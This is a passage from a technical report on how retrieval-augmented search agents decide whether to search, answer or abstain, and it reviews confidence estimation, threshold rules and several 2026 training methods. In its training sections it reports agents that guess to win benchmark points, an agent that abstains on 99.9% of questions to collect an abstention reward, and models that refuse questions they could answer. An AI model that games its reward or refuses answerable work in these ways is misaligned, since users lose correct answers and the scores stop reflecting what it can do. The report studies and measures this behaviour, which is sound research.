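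The gain depends on the agent abstaining when the search fails. If it answered either way, searching would be worth −0.65, which is worse than answering immediately. More generally, a search is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) gives an example from outside document search. A system starts with an audio score and a video score and can acquire a text score. It answers only if two strong scores agree. When the audio and video scores are already strong and agree, the text score can't overturn them, so a system that always acquires it uses more resources to make exactly the same decisions.

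An agent that looks only one search ahead can undervalue multi-hop searches. Finding out who directed Parasite barely improves its chance of naming the director's birth year, so the calculation above gives that search a value of −0.05. But the search supplies the name for the next query. If the first search is certain to find the name and the second has a 0.5 chance of finding the birth passage, the two together are worth 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.30.

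### Where the probability comes from

Everything so far takes p as given. Developers usually estimate it in one of four ways:

| Source | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Often too high |
| Agreement | Sample several answers and count how many match | One misleading passage can make every sample wrong in the same way |
| Token probabilities | Read off the probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Needs access that some providers do not offer |
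| Evidence scores | Have a checker judge the passages | Ignores what the model remembers |

Systems can combine these signals, as Joren and colleagues did with sufficiency and confidence, or learn an estimate directly. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent with a trained component that updates a confidence score each time the agent thinks, searches or reads. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, the agent's normalised calibration error was 0.34 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Even with this special training, the agent was only slightly better calibrated than ordinary models from 2024 and 2025.

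Yuan and colleagues also say that their score reflects how well the evidence supports the current conclusion, and doesn't directly estimate the probability that the final answer is correct. The threshold rule needs that probability. A developer can convert scores into probabilities by comparing past scores with past outcomes, but the conversion may stop working when the questions or documents change.

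### Do models act on their own confidence?

The models in the previous sections carry useful information about whether a question is answerable but don't reliably act on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a model's confidence affects whether it abstains in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions without retrieval, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

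The researchers measured confidence using the token probabilities from the first round. These were far too extreme, so they divided the underlying scores by 4.1, a number chosen using 1,000 other questions, before converting them into probabilities. The resulting confidence predicted abstention in the second round much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. Its likelihood of abstaining changed gradually around that level, with no sharp cut-off.

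The option to abstain reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4% of questions, but it also reduced its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. Right answers fell by 33.7 percentage points and wrong answers by only 22.9, so the option helps only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 1.5 times as much as giving a right one. The prompt encouraged abstention with a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

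To get causal evidence, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and computed the average difference in activations between the two groups. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without any change. Adding the difference at full strength reduced this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

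These effects are large, but they may not come from confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by comparing confidence in the answer with confidence in abstaining, so the added activations may partly encode the inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of the abstention option. The additional abstentions were also poorly targeted. Moving from one extreme to the other cut the answer rate from 93% to 33.5%, but raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

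Telling a model which confidence threshold to use gave uneven results. GPT-4o, told to answer when it was more than 46% confident, still abstained half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma, given the same wording, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the instructed threshold reached 80%. It responded properly only to the best of 20 paraphrases that the researchers tried. A developer who knows how much harm an error does would probably do better to calibrate a confidence score and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

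### How often current models guess

Newer models still differ enormously in their willingness to guess. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without retrieval. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has a measure called the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

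The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came next at 8%.

The hallucination rate also differs from the share of questions a model answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Its implied hallucination rate is roughly 57%, far above the 4% of the two Gemini models.

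Whether Fable guesses too much depends on λ. Fable has the highest net score, which sets λ at 1. At λ = 9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than refusing every question. The test covers only memory, so it doesn't measure how these models behave when given incomplete passages. But a developer who swaps one frontier model for another may be changing the agent's effective threshold without realising it.

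### A controller that decides after every search

*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) uses ordinary software to choose among six actions: retrieve, rewrite the query, verify the passages, answer, stop, or abstain. The language model writes the queries and answers.

After each search, a language model acting as a verifier reads the question, the passages and any draft answer. It returns four scores from 0 to 1: how well the passages support a complete answer, how badly they conflict, what share of the required information is missing, and how uncertain a careful reader would remain. Software adds three more measures: the relevance of the passages, the novelty of the latest ones, and the share of the token budget already used.

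The controller uses these seven measurements in two ways. It keeps running estimates of properties such as reliability and conflict, blending each new reading with the last so that one odd verdict does not decide the matter. It also estimates the probability that the model would answer correctly now, using a logistic formula that Pu fitted to 300 HotpotQA questions. Then it applies its rules in order:

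1. If conflict is at least 0.50 or reliability is below 0.30, correct the evidence: remove the passages that the verifier marked as unhelpful, rewrite the query and search for replacements. The system can also do this whenever the verifier marks any passages as unhelpful.
2. If the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.50, answer.
3. If the budget allows and another search has at least a 0.10 chance of making the question answerable, search again.
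4. If the previous search added little that was new (novelty below 0.20), rewrite the query before that search.
5. Otherwise stop and give the best available answer, or abstain.

The estimate in the third rule plays the same part as the 0.3 in the worked example above. Pu calls it the flip probability:

p_flip = σ(a + b × searches so far + c × novelty + d × sufficiency), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

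Here a, b, c and d are fitted weights, and sufficiency is the running estimate of whether the evidence is enough. Without fitted weights, the software uses fixed values of 59% for the first search, 7.3% for the second and 5% for later ones. Because 7.3% is below the 10% minimum, only the correction step can start a second search.

Low confidence alone doesn't justify abstaining because it has several possible causes. If a fact is missing, the agent should search for it. If two passages disagree, it should check them. It should abstain only when the evidence is inadequate and another search is unlikely to fix that. For the same reason, the agent in the arithmetic above, which has a 0.6 chance of being right, should search again.

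In one of Pu's examples, the controller handled the question "Private Music signed the drummer who was part of which English group?" The first search returned five passages, only one of them useful, and the estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.49. The software kept only the useful passage, which named Ringo Starr, so the model searched for his group. That search returned three passages, none of which mentioned Starr or the Beatles. Even so, the estimate rose to 0.53, just over the threshold, and the model answered "The Beatles".

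The answer was right, but it came from the model's memory. Pu acknowledges this. The design allows it because the prompt asks for the model's best answer even when the documents are incomplete, so the fitted probability reflects what the model remembers as well as what the documents contain. That probability is better read as the chance that the model will answer correctly than as the chance that the documents contain the answer.

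The threshold of 0.50 corresponds to λ = 1. The fitted formula limits how far it can be raised, because with every measurement between 0 and 1, the published weights keep the probability between about 0.41 and 0.79. At λ = 9, the controller would therefore never answer. The controller's Brier score was 0.224, compared with 0.250 for giving every question the same probability, so its estimate is informative but weak.

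### What BeliefRAG gained

Pu tested the controller with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1.

| Method | Three multi-hop benchmarks | Three single-fact benchmarks | All six | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.319 | 0.496 | 0.407 | 100 |
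| One search | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.514 | 2,820 |
| CRAG, an earlier method that replaces poor passages | 0.577 | 0.529 | 0.553 | 4,970 |
| Fixed schedule of repeated searches | 0.573 | 0.537 | 0.555 | 6,350 |
| BeliefRAG | 0.621 | 0.522 | 0.572 | 3,890 |

BeliefRAG's overall lead of 0.017 over repeated searching could easily be due to chance with 600 questions. Its 39% token saving is more convincing, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern (0.552 against 0.523, with 35% fewer tokens). With gpt-oss-120b, BeliefRAG beat repeated searching on all three multi-hop benchmarks but on only one single-fact benchmark, Natural Questions. With Qwen3-32B, it was ahead on every benchmark except TriviaQA. Retrieval may not help much on TriviaQA, since gpt-oss-120b scored higher without it (0.766) than with any form of it.

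In a separate test on multi-hop questions, the full controller reached an accuracy of 0.680. Accuracy fell to 0.630 when Pu removed the correction step, removed verification, or had the controller delete weak passages without searching for replacements. Detecting a weak passage apparently helped little unless the controller also found a better one. Shuffling the probability estimates between comparable situations also lowered accuracy, from 0.685 to 0.650, and raised the average number of searches from 1.48 to 1.81.

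These experiments provide much more evidence about when to search than about when to abstain. An abstention scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer, so no controller can gain from abstaining. This scoring amounts to setting λ = 0.

The estimate also became less reliable on other kinds of document. Pu measured how often it ranked an answerable situation above an unanswerable one, where chance is 0.5, and found 0.775 with Wikipedia passages but 0.651 with web snippets. On questions with planted misinformation, BeliefRAG repeated the false answer 25% of the time, compared with 35–41% for the other methods tested. Its formula for the probability of a correct answer gives conflict between passages a weight of zero, because the questions used to fit it contained almost none.

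### Choosing a threshold from past results

Selective prediction means answering only when a score passes a threshold. A developer can choose the threshold by trying several values on questions with known answers. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports such a trial for a RAG system using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 27.1% to 21.0%.

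For every 100 questions, the higher threshold removed about 7.2 wrong answers and 2.5 right ones. That is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.35 points, as it is in most real uses. Still, 21% of the remaining answers were wrong, so at λ = 9 the system would do better to abstain on every question than to use either threshold.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A trial like this describes past questions. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee about new ones. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied one to systems that search up to three times before answering. Their method removes doubtful claims from an answer and abstains if none are left:

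1. Split each answer into separate claims, and score each claim by how similar its best matching document is to both the claim and the question.
2. For each of n calibration questions, use a language model with access to the reference answer to label the claims as supported or not. Find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims.
3. Sort these n cut-offs. For an error rate of α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
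4. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below that cut-off.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is supported. It requires correct labels and exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new question with any calibration question wouldn't change the statistics. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the cut-off is then higher and more claims are deleted.

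An answer with no claims left counts as a success, since it contains nothing unsupported. This makes the headline figures look much better than what users would see. Without filtering, 56–76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. At a target of 95%, the figure was 96–97%, but only 10–51% of answers still contained anything. Two of the six combinations show how differently this can turn out:

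| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA: answers with any claims left | Of these, fully supported | GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions: answers with any claims left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 85.4% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 51.4% | 93.8% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

Stricter targets made the remaining answers more reliable for Llama on TriviaQA. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, they removed most of the answers and left the rest about as unreliable as before. When GPT-4o-mini does answer a question on this dataset, there is a 28% chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim, despite the "95%" guarantee. This is possible because the guarantee covers the average over all questions, including those that get an empty reply.

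The small calibration set probably made the filtering stricter than necessary. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the third step selects the cut-off at position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. That is the highest cut-off, so a single atypical question can set the threshold for all questions.

### Changing documents and repeated searches

Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for a working agent. If a company adds a thousand documents to its collection after calibration, or its customers start asking about a new product, the new questions are no longer exchangeable with those used for calibration. The guarantee then lapses without any visible sign. Recalibrating would restore it but requires new questions with checked answers.

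The guarantee still holds when an agent searches several times, as long as the process stays the same, because Rehman and Yeh treat the whole process, from the question to the final answer, as one example. A problem arises when an agent checks its confidence after every search and answers as soon as the score passes a threshold. Each check is another chance to pass by luck, as in the Ringo Starr example, where the estimate crossed 0.50 after a search that had found nothing useful.

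One remedy is to divide the permitted errors between the stages. Rehman and Yeh describe a method called MiCP that does this across the turns of a conversation or search and lets the agent stop early. For example, suppose a two-stage system may answer at most 10% of questions wrongly. It could set one threshold for answering from memory, so that at most 4% of questions get a wrong answer at that stage, and another for answering after retrieval, so that at most 6% do. If neither threshold is met, it abstains. The total can't exceed 10%, however the two kinds of error are related. But every extra stage takes a share of the same allowance, so an agent that may search 20 times would need very strict thresholds.

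Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong probability that every step is right, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at each one. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and at each it reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Multiplying gives a 64% chance that both steps are right, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The true figure is 80% if the errors always occur together and 60% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, and find that errors in real agent runs are linked because each step builds on the agent's earlier output.

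Lin and colleagues also measured calibration at checkpoints during runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, when a search agent is most likely to be deciding whether to answer.

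## Can agents be trained to abstain when the evidence runs out?

Controllers and thresholds correct a model's behaviour from outside, without changing the model. Training could instead teach the model when to abstain. Several methods now do this with some success, but the usual way of training search agents makes them worse at judging when to abstain.

### Why ordinary scoring favours guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers RAG agents, which still score better on average by guessing than by abstaining when a search finds nothing useful.

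Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. They propose stating the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. This gives the model the threshold rule from the previous section explicitly. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

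The proof shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much a particular kind of training changes a model. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues provided some evidence in 2025 with *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of questions that models should decline. Fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The later results on reasoning from Xie and colleagues and from Thakur and colleagues are less clear, but both studies varied how much an already trained model reasons rather than training it to reason.

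### What reinforcement learning did to search agents

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, software scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent that another group had made from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Both had instructions to reply "I don't know" if they could not solve the question. On 80 multi-hop questions, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

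| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41 | 36 | 3 |

Before training, the model abstained on 15 of the 47 questions it did not get right (32%). Afterwards it abstained on 3 of 39 (8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that training weakened the model's awareness of its limits. That seems right, although the sample is small. The trained agent is still better for many purposes. It gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is less than twice the credit for a right one.

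*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline using a different method. It measured how well a model's uncertainty separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, on a scale where 50 is chance. The untrained model's signal was already weak, at 59.5, and three search agents trained from it by standard methods all scored lower.

The training algorithm explains why abstention declines. A common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

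advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, an abstention can never score above its group's average. Training then discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers whenever some attempts in the group are right. If none are right, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

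### A reward for abstaining when every attempt fails

Liu and colleagues' method, Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO), fills this gap. It adds 0.5 points for an abstention, but only if no attempt in the group of attempts at the same question is right. This condition is used to test whether the agent can answer the question.

Suppose an agent attempts "When was the director of Parasite born?" eight times. The table shows how BAPO treats the abstentions late in training, with right answers earning 1 point and wrong answers earning 0.

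| Eight attempts | Bonus for abstaining | Advantage of an abstention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 3 wrong, 3 abstain | none | −0.58 | abstaining becomes less likely |
| 5 give the same wrong year, 3 abstain | 0.5 | +1.29 | abstaining becomes more likely |
| 5 give different wrong years, 3 abstain | none | 0 | no change |
| 8 wrong | – | – | BAPO draws new attempts, up to twice |

In the second row, the average reward is 3 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Each abstention therefore has an advantage of (0.5 − 0.19) / 0.24, or about 1.29. The third row is an exception, which the next part explains.

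The published formula is a little stricter. It rewards each answer with a score from 0 to 1 based on how much its text overlaps with the reference, and the bonus applies only if no attempt scores above 0. Taken literally, the formula would also cancel the bonus when a wrong answer partly matches the reference.

The size of the bonus implies a threshold for answering. The expected bonus for abstaining is 0.5 times the probability that all seven other attempts fail. If those seven all give answers, each with an independent chance p of being right, then answering has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 15%, ignoring the rescaling within groups. This low threshold suits uses where a wrong answer does little harm.

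But the threshold moves as the agent changes. If the other seven attempts all abstain, none of them can be right, so the eighth is certain to get the bonus for abstaining and should answer only if p exceeds 50%. The expected reward for abstaining therefore rises as the agent abstains more often. This may explain why, when Liu and colleagues tried the bonus without further safeguards, the agent began to abstain on hard questions instead of learning to solve them, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

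### Keeping the agent from abstaining for the reward

BAPO therefore adds a modulator, a pair of rules that switch the bonus on and off.

The first rule depends on the stage of training. Early on, the bonus is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses, so the agent focuses on learning to search. The bonus turns on once the agent's score on validation questions has stopped improving for several steps. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps, then rose to more than 25% after the switch.

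The second rule, which applies after the switch, turns off the bonus for any question where eight attempts produce at least four different answers. Liu and colleagues treat this variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring. But varied answers are also a standard sign of low confidence, so the rule withholds the bonus on some of the questions where abstaining is most appropriate.

They tested the rules by removing them from a 3-billion-parameter agent:

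| Version | Right, all questions | Right, when answering | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the variety rule | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Without either rule | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 points for every abstention | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

The stage rule appears to account for most of the two rules' effect. Removing only the variety rule changed little, but removing both doubled the abstention rate and lowered accuracy by seven points.

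### What BAPO gained

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 multi-hop questions, with up to three searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Method | Right, all questions | Right, when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits abstention, no training | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers and justified abstentions | 21.7% | 52.2% |
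| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 57.8% |

The reported 11.8% gain in accuracy on answered questions is relative, and equals 6.1 percentage points. For every 100 questions, ordinary reinforcement learning produced about 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones, while BAPO produced about 51 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 14 abstentions. Giving up one right answer to avoid twelve wrong ones is a good trade in almost any application.

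Even so, the agent abstained on only about a quarter of the questions it didn't get right. Some of its abstentions were also unnecessary. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues gave the questions it had abstained on to the agent with ordinary training and judged that agent on the best of five attempts. The second agent failed on about 77% of these questions, so a similar agent could have answered roughly a quarter of them.

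The pattern held for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose 9.1 points on the questions it answered but fell 2.6 points across all questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly that, on mathematics problems without retrieval, moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Neither result comes from a frontier model or an agent searching the live web.

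### Setting the reward by the difficulty of the question

BAPO discovers during training which questions are out of reach. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, estimate this beforehand. They run an earlier version of the agent on every training question and record p, the share of attempts that are right, treating anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining on that question is

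1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the agent almost never gets right and 0.13 on one that it gets right half the time. A second term lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected in the current batch of questions and raises it when it abstains less often, which works against the runaway abstention that BAPO's stage rule is meant to prevent.

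A right answer earns 1, so the basic reward favours abstaining when p is below about 25% for γ = 0.2 and below 50% for γ = 1. No permitted value of γ raises the threshold above 50%.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, including one that gives every abstention the same reward. The agents started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to search by imitating a stronger one. The last two columns give net scores calculated from the published rates, with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer in the first and 3 points in the second.

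| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, cost 1 | Net score, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Adjusted reward, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| Adjusted reward, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 | −1.9 |

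The adjusted reward has an advantage at low penalties. With γ = 0.2, it produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2 but four more right answers per 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues prefer this setting because it scores highest on their chosen measure, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy on the questions the agent answers. It scored 0.585, compared with 0.562 for the best simple method, which mixed unanswerable questions into the training data.

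When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the fixed reward of 0.8 gives almost the same score as the best adjusted reward. When a wrong answer loses three times as many, the fixed reward gives a higher score. This is as expected from the thresholds, because a fixed reward of 0.8 favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

A fixed reward for abstaining can teach an agent to abstain too often, though. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, a reward of 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. An agent that has not yet learned to search is rarely right, so it can expect more reward from abstaining than from answering, even when the guaranteed reward is tiny. The adjusted reward avoided this problem.

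### Learning from labels and from the model's own belief

The two methods above learn the boundary from repeated success and failure. Sun and colleagues' Divide-Then-Align instead labels it in advance, using the four combinations of memory and retrieved text described in the first section. It turns these into 10,000 preference examples, each pairing a response to encourage with one to discourage. If either source holds the answer, the correct answer ranks above "I don't know". If neither does, "I don't know" ranks above even the correct answer, because Sun and colleagues worry that rewarding a lucky guess would encourage speculation.

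They applied this to models that earlier training had made good at ignoring irrelevant passages but almost unable to abstain. For one based on Llama 2 7B, the share of questions with either a right answer or a proper abstention rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, compared with 51.4% for a simple check on the consistency of sampled answers. But the share of answerable questions that the model got right fell from 70.2% to 63.7%, and 38% of its abstentions were over-refusals. These models date from 2023, but a version based on Llama 3 8B improved by a similar amount.

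*Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four combinations to reinforcement learning. Its method, KbPO, estimates the model's certainty from how often it answers correctly without retrieval, and a second language model rates the retrieved passages. Together these determine the expected behaviour: combine both sources, rely on the passages, rely on memory, or refuse. A judge model then classifies what the agent did, and the agent's reward goes up or down by a fixed amount depending on whether it matches the expected behaviour.

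In the main result, the average failure rate over nine benchmarks drops from 69.3% for Search-R1, a standard search agent, to 58.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. But the failure rate is 100% minus the answer score minus the refusal rate. Every refusal therefore counts as a success, even when the agent could have answered the question, and an agent that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero.

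With the 3-billion-parameter model, KbPO's failure rate was 7.9 points lower than Search-R1's, but it refused 14.1% of questions. If Search-R1 refused few or none, it gave better answers overall. KbPO's refusals also don't closely match question difficulty. It refused 16.1% of questions on TriviaQA, where its answers scored highest, and 2.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they scored much lower. Removing the reward for matching the expected behaviour lowered the average answer score on five benchmarks from 28.1 to 20.8, which is better evidence for the method.

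MetaRAG needs neither advance labels nor a judge. At each step, Qi and colleagues ask the model separately whether it can answer the question confidently from what it has found, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A step is consistent if the model searches when "No" is more likely or answers when "Yes" is. The total reward is

R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however consistent the steps that led to it. This matters, because accuracy fell when Qi and colleagues also rewarded consistency in failed attempts.

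With a 7-billion-parameter model, MetaRAG averaged 45.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for GiGPO, the best competing method. MetaRAG used 1.74 searches per question and GiGPO used 1.25. The belief reward mainly reduced the number of searches. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter agent was slightly more accurate (41.9% against 41.7%) but searched 2.14 times per question instead of 1.60. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from a simpler part of the method, which has the model check a proposed action before choosing its own.

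MetaRAG also has no option to abstain. An agent that correctly believes its evidence is insufficient can only keep searching until it reaches the limit, and then gets no reward unless it guesses correctly. The method trains an agent to decide when to stop searching, but it would need a reward for abstaining to train the agent to abstain as well.

### Refusing what the model already knows

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain in the wrong places, and irrelevant passages make this worse. Zhou and colleagues measured over-refusal in Qwen2.5-7B on simple factual questions in Chinese, before and after several kinds of refusal training:

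| Training | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One supporting, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning with irrelevant passages | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuning with supporting passages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When given ten irrelevant passages, the model with no refusal training refused more than a third of the questions it could answer from memory. R-tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without retrieval, almost doubled that rate. The model in the last row looks perfect only because it never refused a question.

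Fine-tuning with irrelevant passages did best when the search had failed. It raised the share of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals from 29.0% to 62.0%. But when a supporting passage was present, the same training lowered that share from 86.3% to 78.7%. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the search fails, which a developer can measure on past questions.

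If a system must answer only from its documents, the refusals in the middle column are correct, and R-tuning's 67.8% is an improvement. The figures in the last column are harder to defend because the passages there contain the answer.

### Does the model learn its memory or its evidence?

Chen and colleagues, who built RINSE, object that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to recognise what it already knows. A model trained this way might abstain on questions about obscure topics and answer those about famous ones without judging the evidence.

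One way to test this is to keep the question fixed and change only the passages. A model that had learned nothing but the limits of its memory would make the same decision each time. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, build training data of this kind. Each of their 2,400 questions comes with four sets of passages. For the Parasite question, they might be:

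| Level | Passages | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | award | abstain |
| Partial | director | abstain |
| Sufficient | director, birth | answer |
| Redundant | director, birth, award | answer |

Training compares the probability of the answer's first word with that of a special abstention token. It penalises the model if the answer word is more probable than the token when the evidence is partial, if it is not clearly more probable when the evidence is sufficient, or if adding redundant passages lowers its probability relative to the token's.

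Sato and colleagues compared this training method with three others on the same 3-billion-parameter model. The second column gives the share of questions on which the model first favoured answering at exactly the level where the evidence became sufficient.

| Training | Switched at the right level | Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
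| Sufficient passages only | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Sure-or-unsure labels, then an answer | 41.2% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Abstain-or-answer label at each level | 78.1% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| Evidence-boundary training | 80.7% | 9.5% | 23.4% |

The simple baseline in the third row uses the same four sets of passages without the extra penalties, and it scores only 2.6 points below the method that has them. With one model and one training run, that gap could be chance. The baseline is also far better at keeping its answer when redundant passages are added (90.4% against 71.9%). The labelled evidence seems to matter much more than the extra penalties.

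The question and the model's memory stay the same in this test while the decision changes, so memory limits can't explain the 81% success rate or the baseline's 78%. Even a small model can therefore learn to base abstention on its passages. But these labels describe the evidence, so the result only partly answers the objection about rewards that depend on whether the answer was right.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the objection has merit when the labels come from memory. Given one supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones, the original model correctly answered 73.8% of the questions it could not answer from memory. It answered 68.2% after R-tuning and 59.1% after fine-tuning with irrelevant passages. The tuned models had learned to refuse questions they could not answer from memory, even when one of the passages contained the answer.

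BAPO and the method from Zhang and colleagues probably fall somewhere in between. Their agents search during every attempt, so success depends partly on the evidence they find. But an agent that finds nothing and answers correctly from memory still earns full reward, while abstaining on that question earns less or nothing. The results compare abstention across different questions, so they cannot show how much the agents learned about evidence and how much about memory.

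The evidence-boundary results may partly reflect the amount of text, since sufficient sets tend to contain more of it than partial ones. Chen and colleagues showed that, on some tests, simply counting passages can look like judging sufficiency. Sato and colleagues' model also did worst on unanswerable questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, giving unsupported answers to 18.0% of them. They attribute this to passages that mention the right names but lack the fact connecting them, which is often the case in partial retrieval.

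### Training a stated confidence instead

All the abstention rewards above build a threshold into the model, so a developer who needs a more cautious agent has to retrain it. Developers can instead train the model to give a confidence c with each answer and let whoever deploys it set the threshold.

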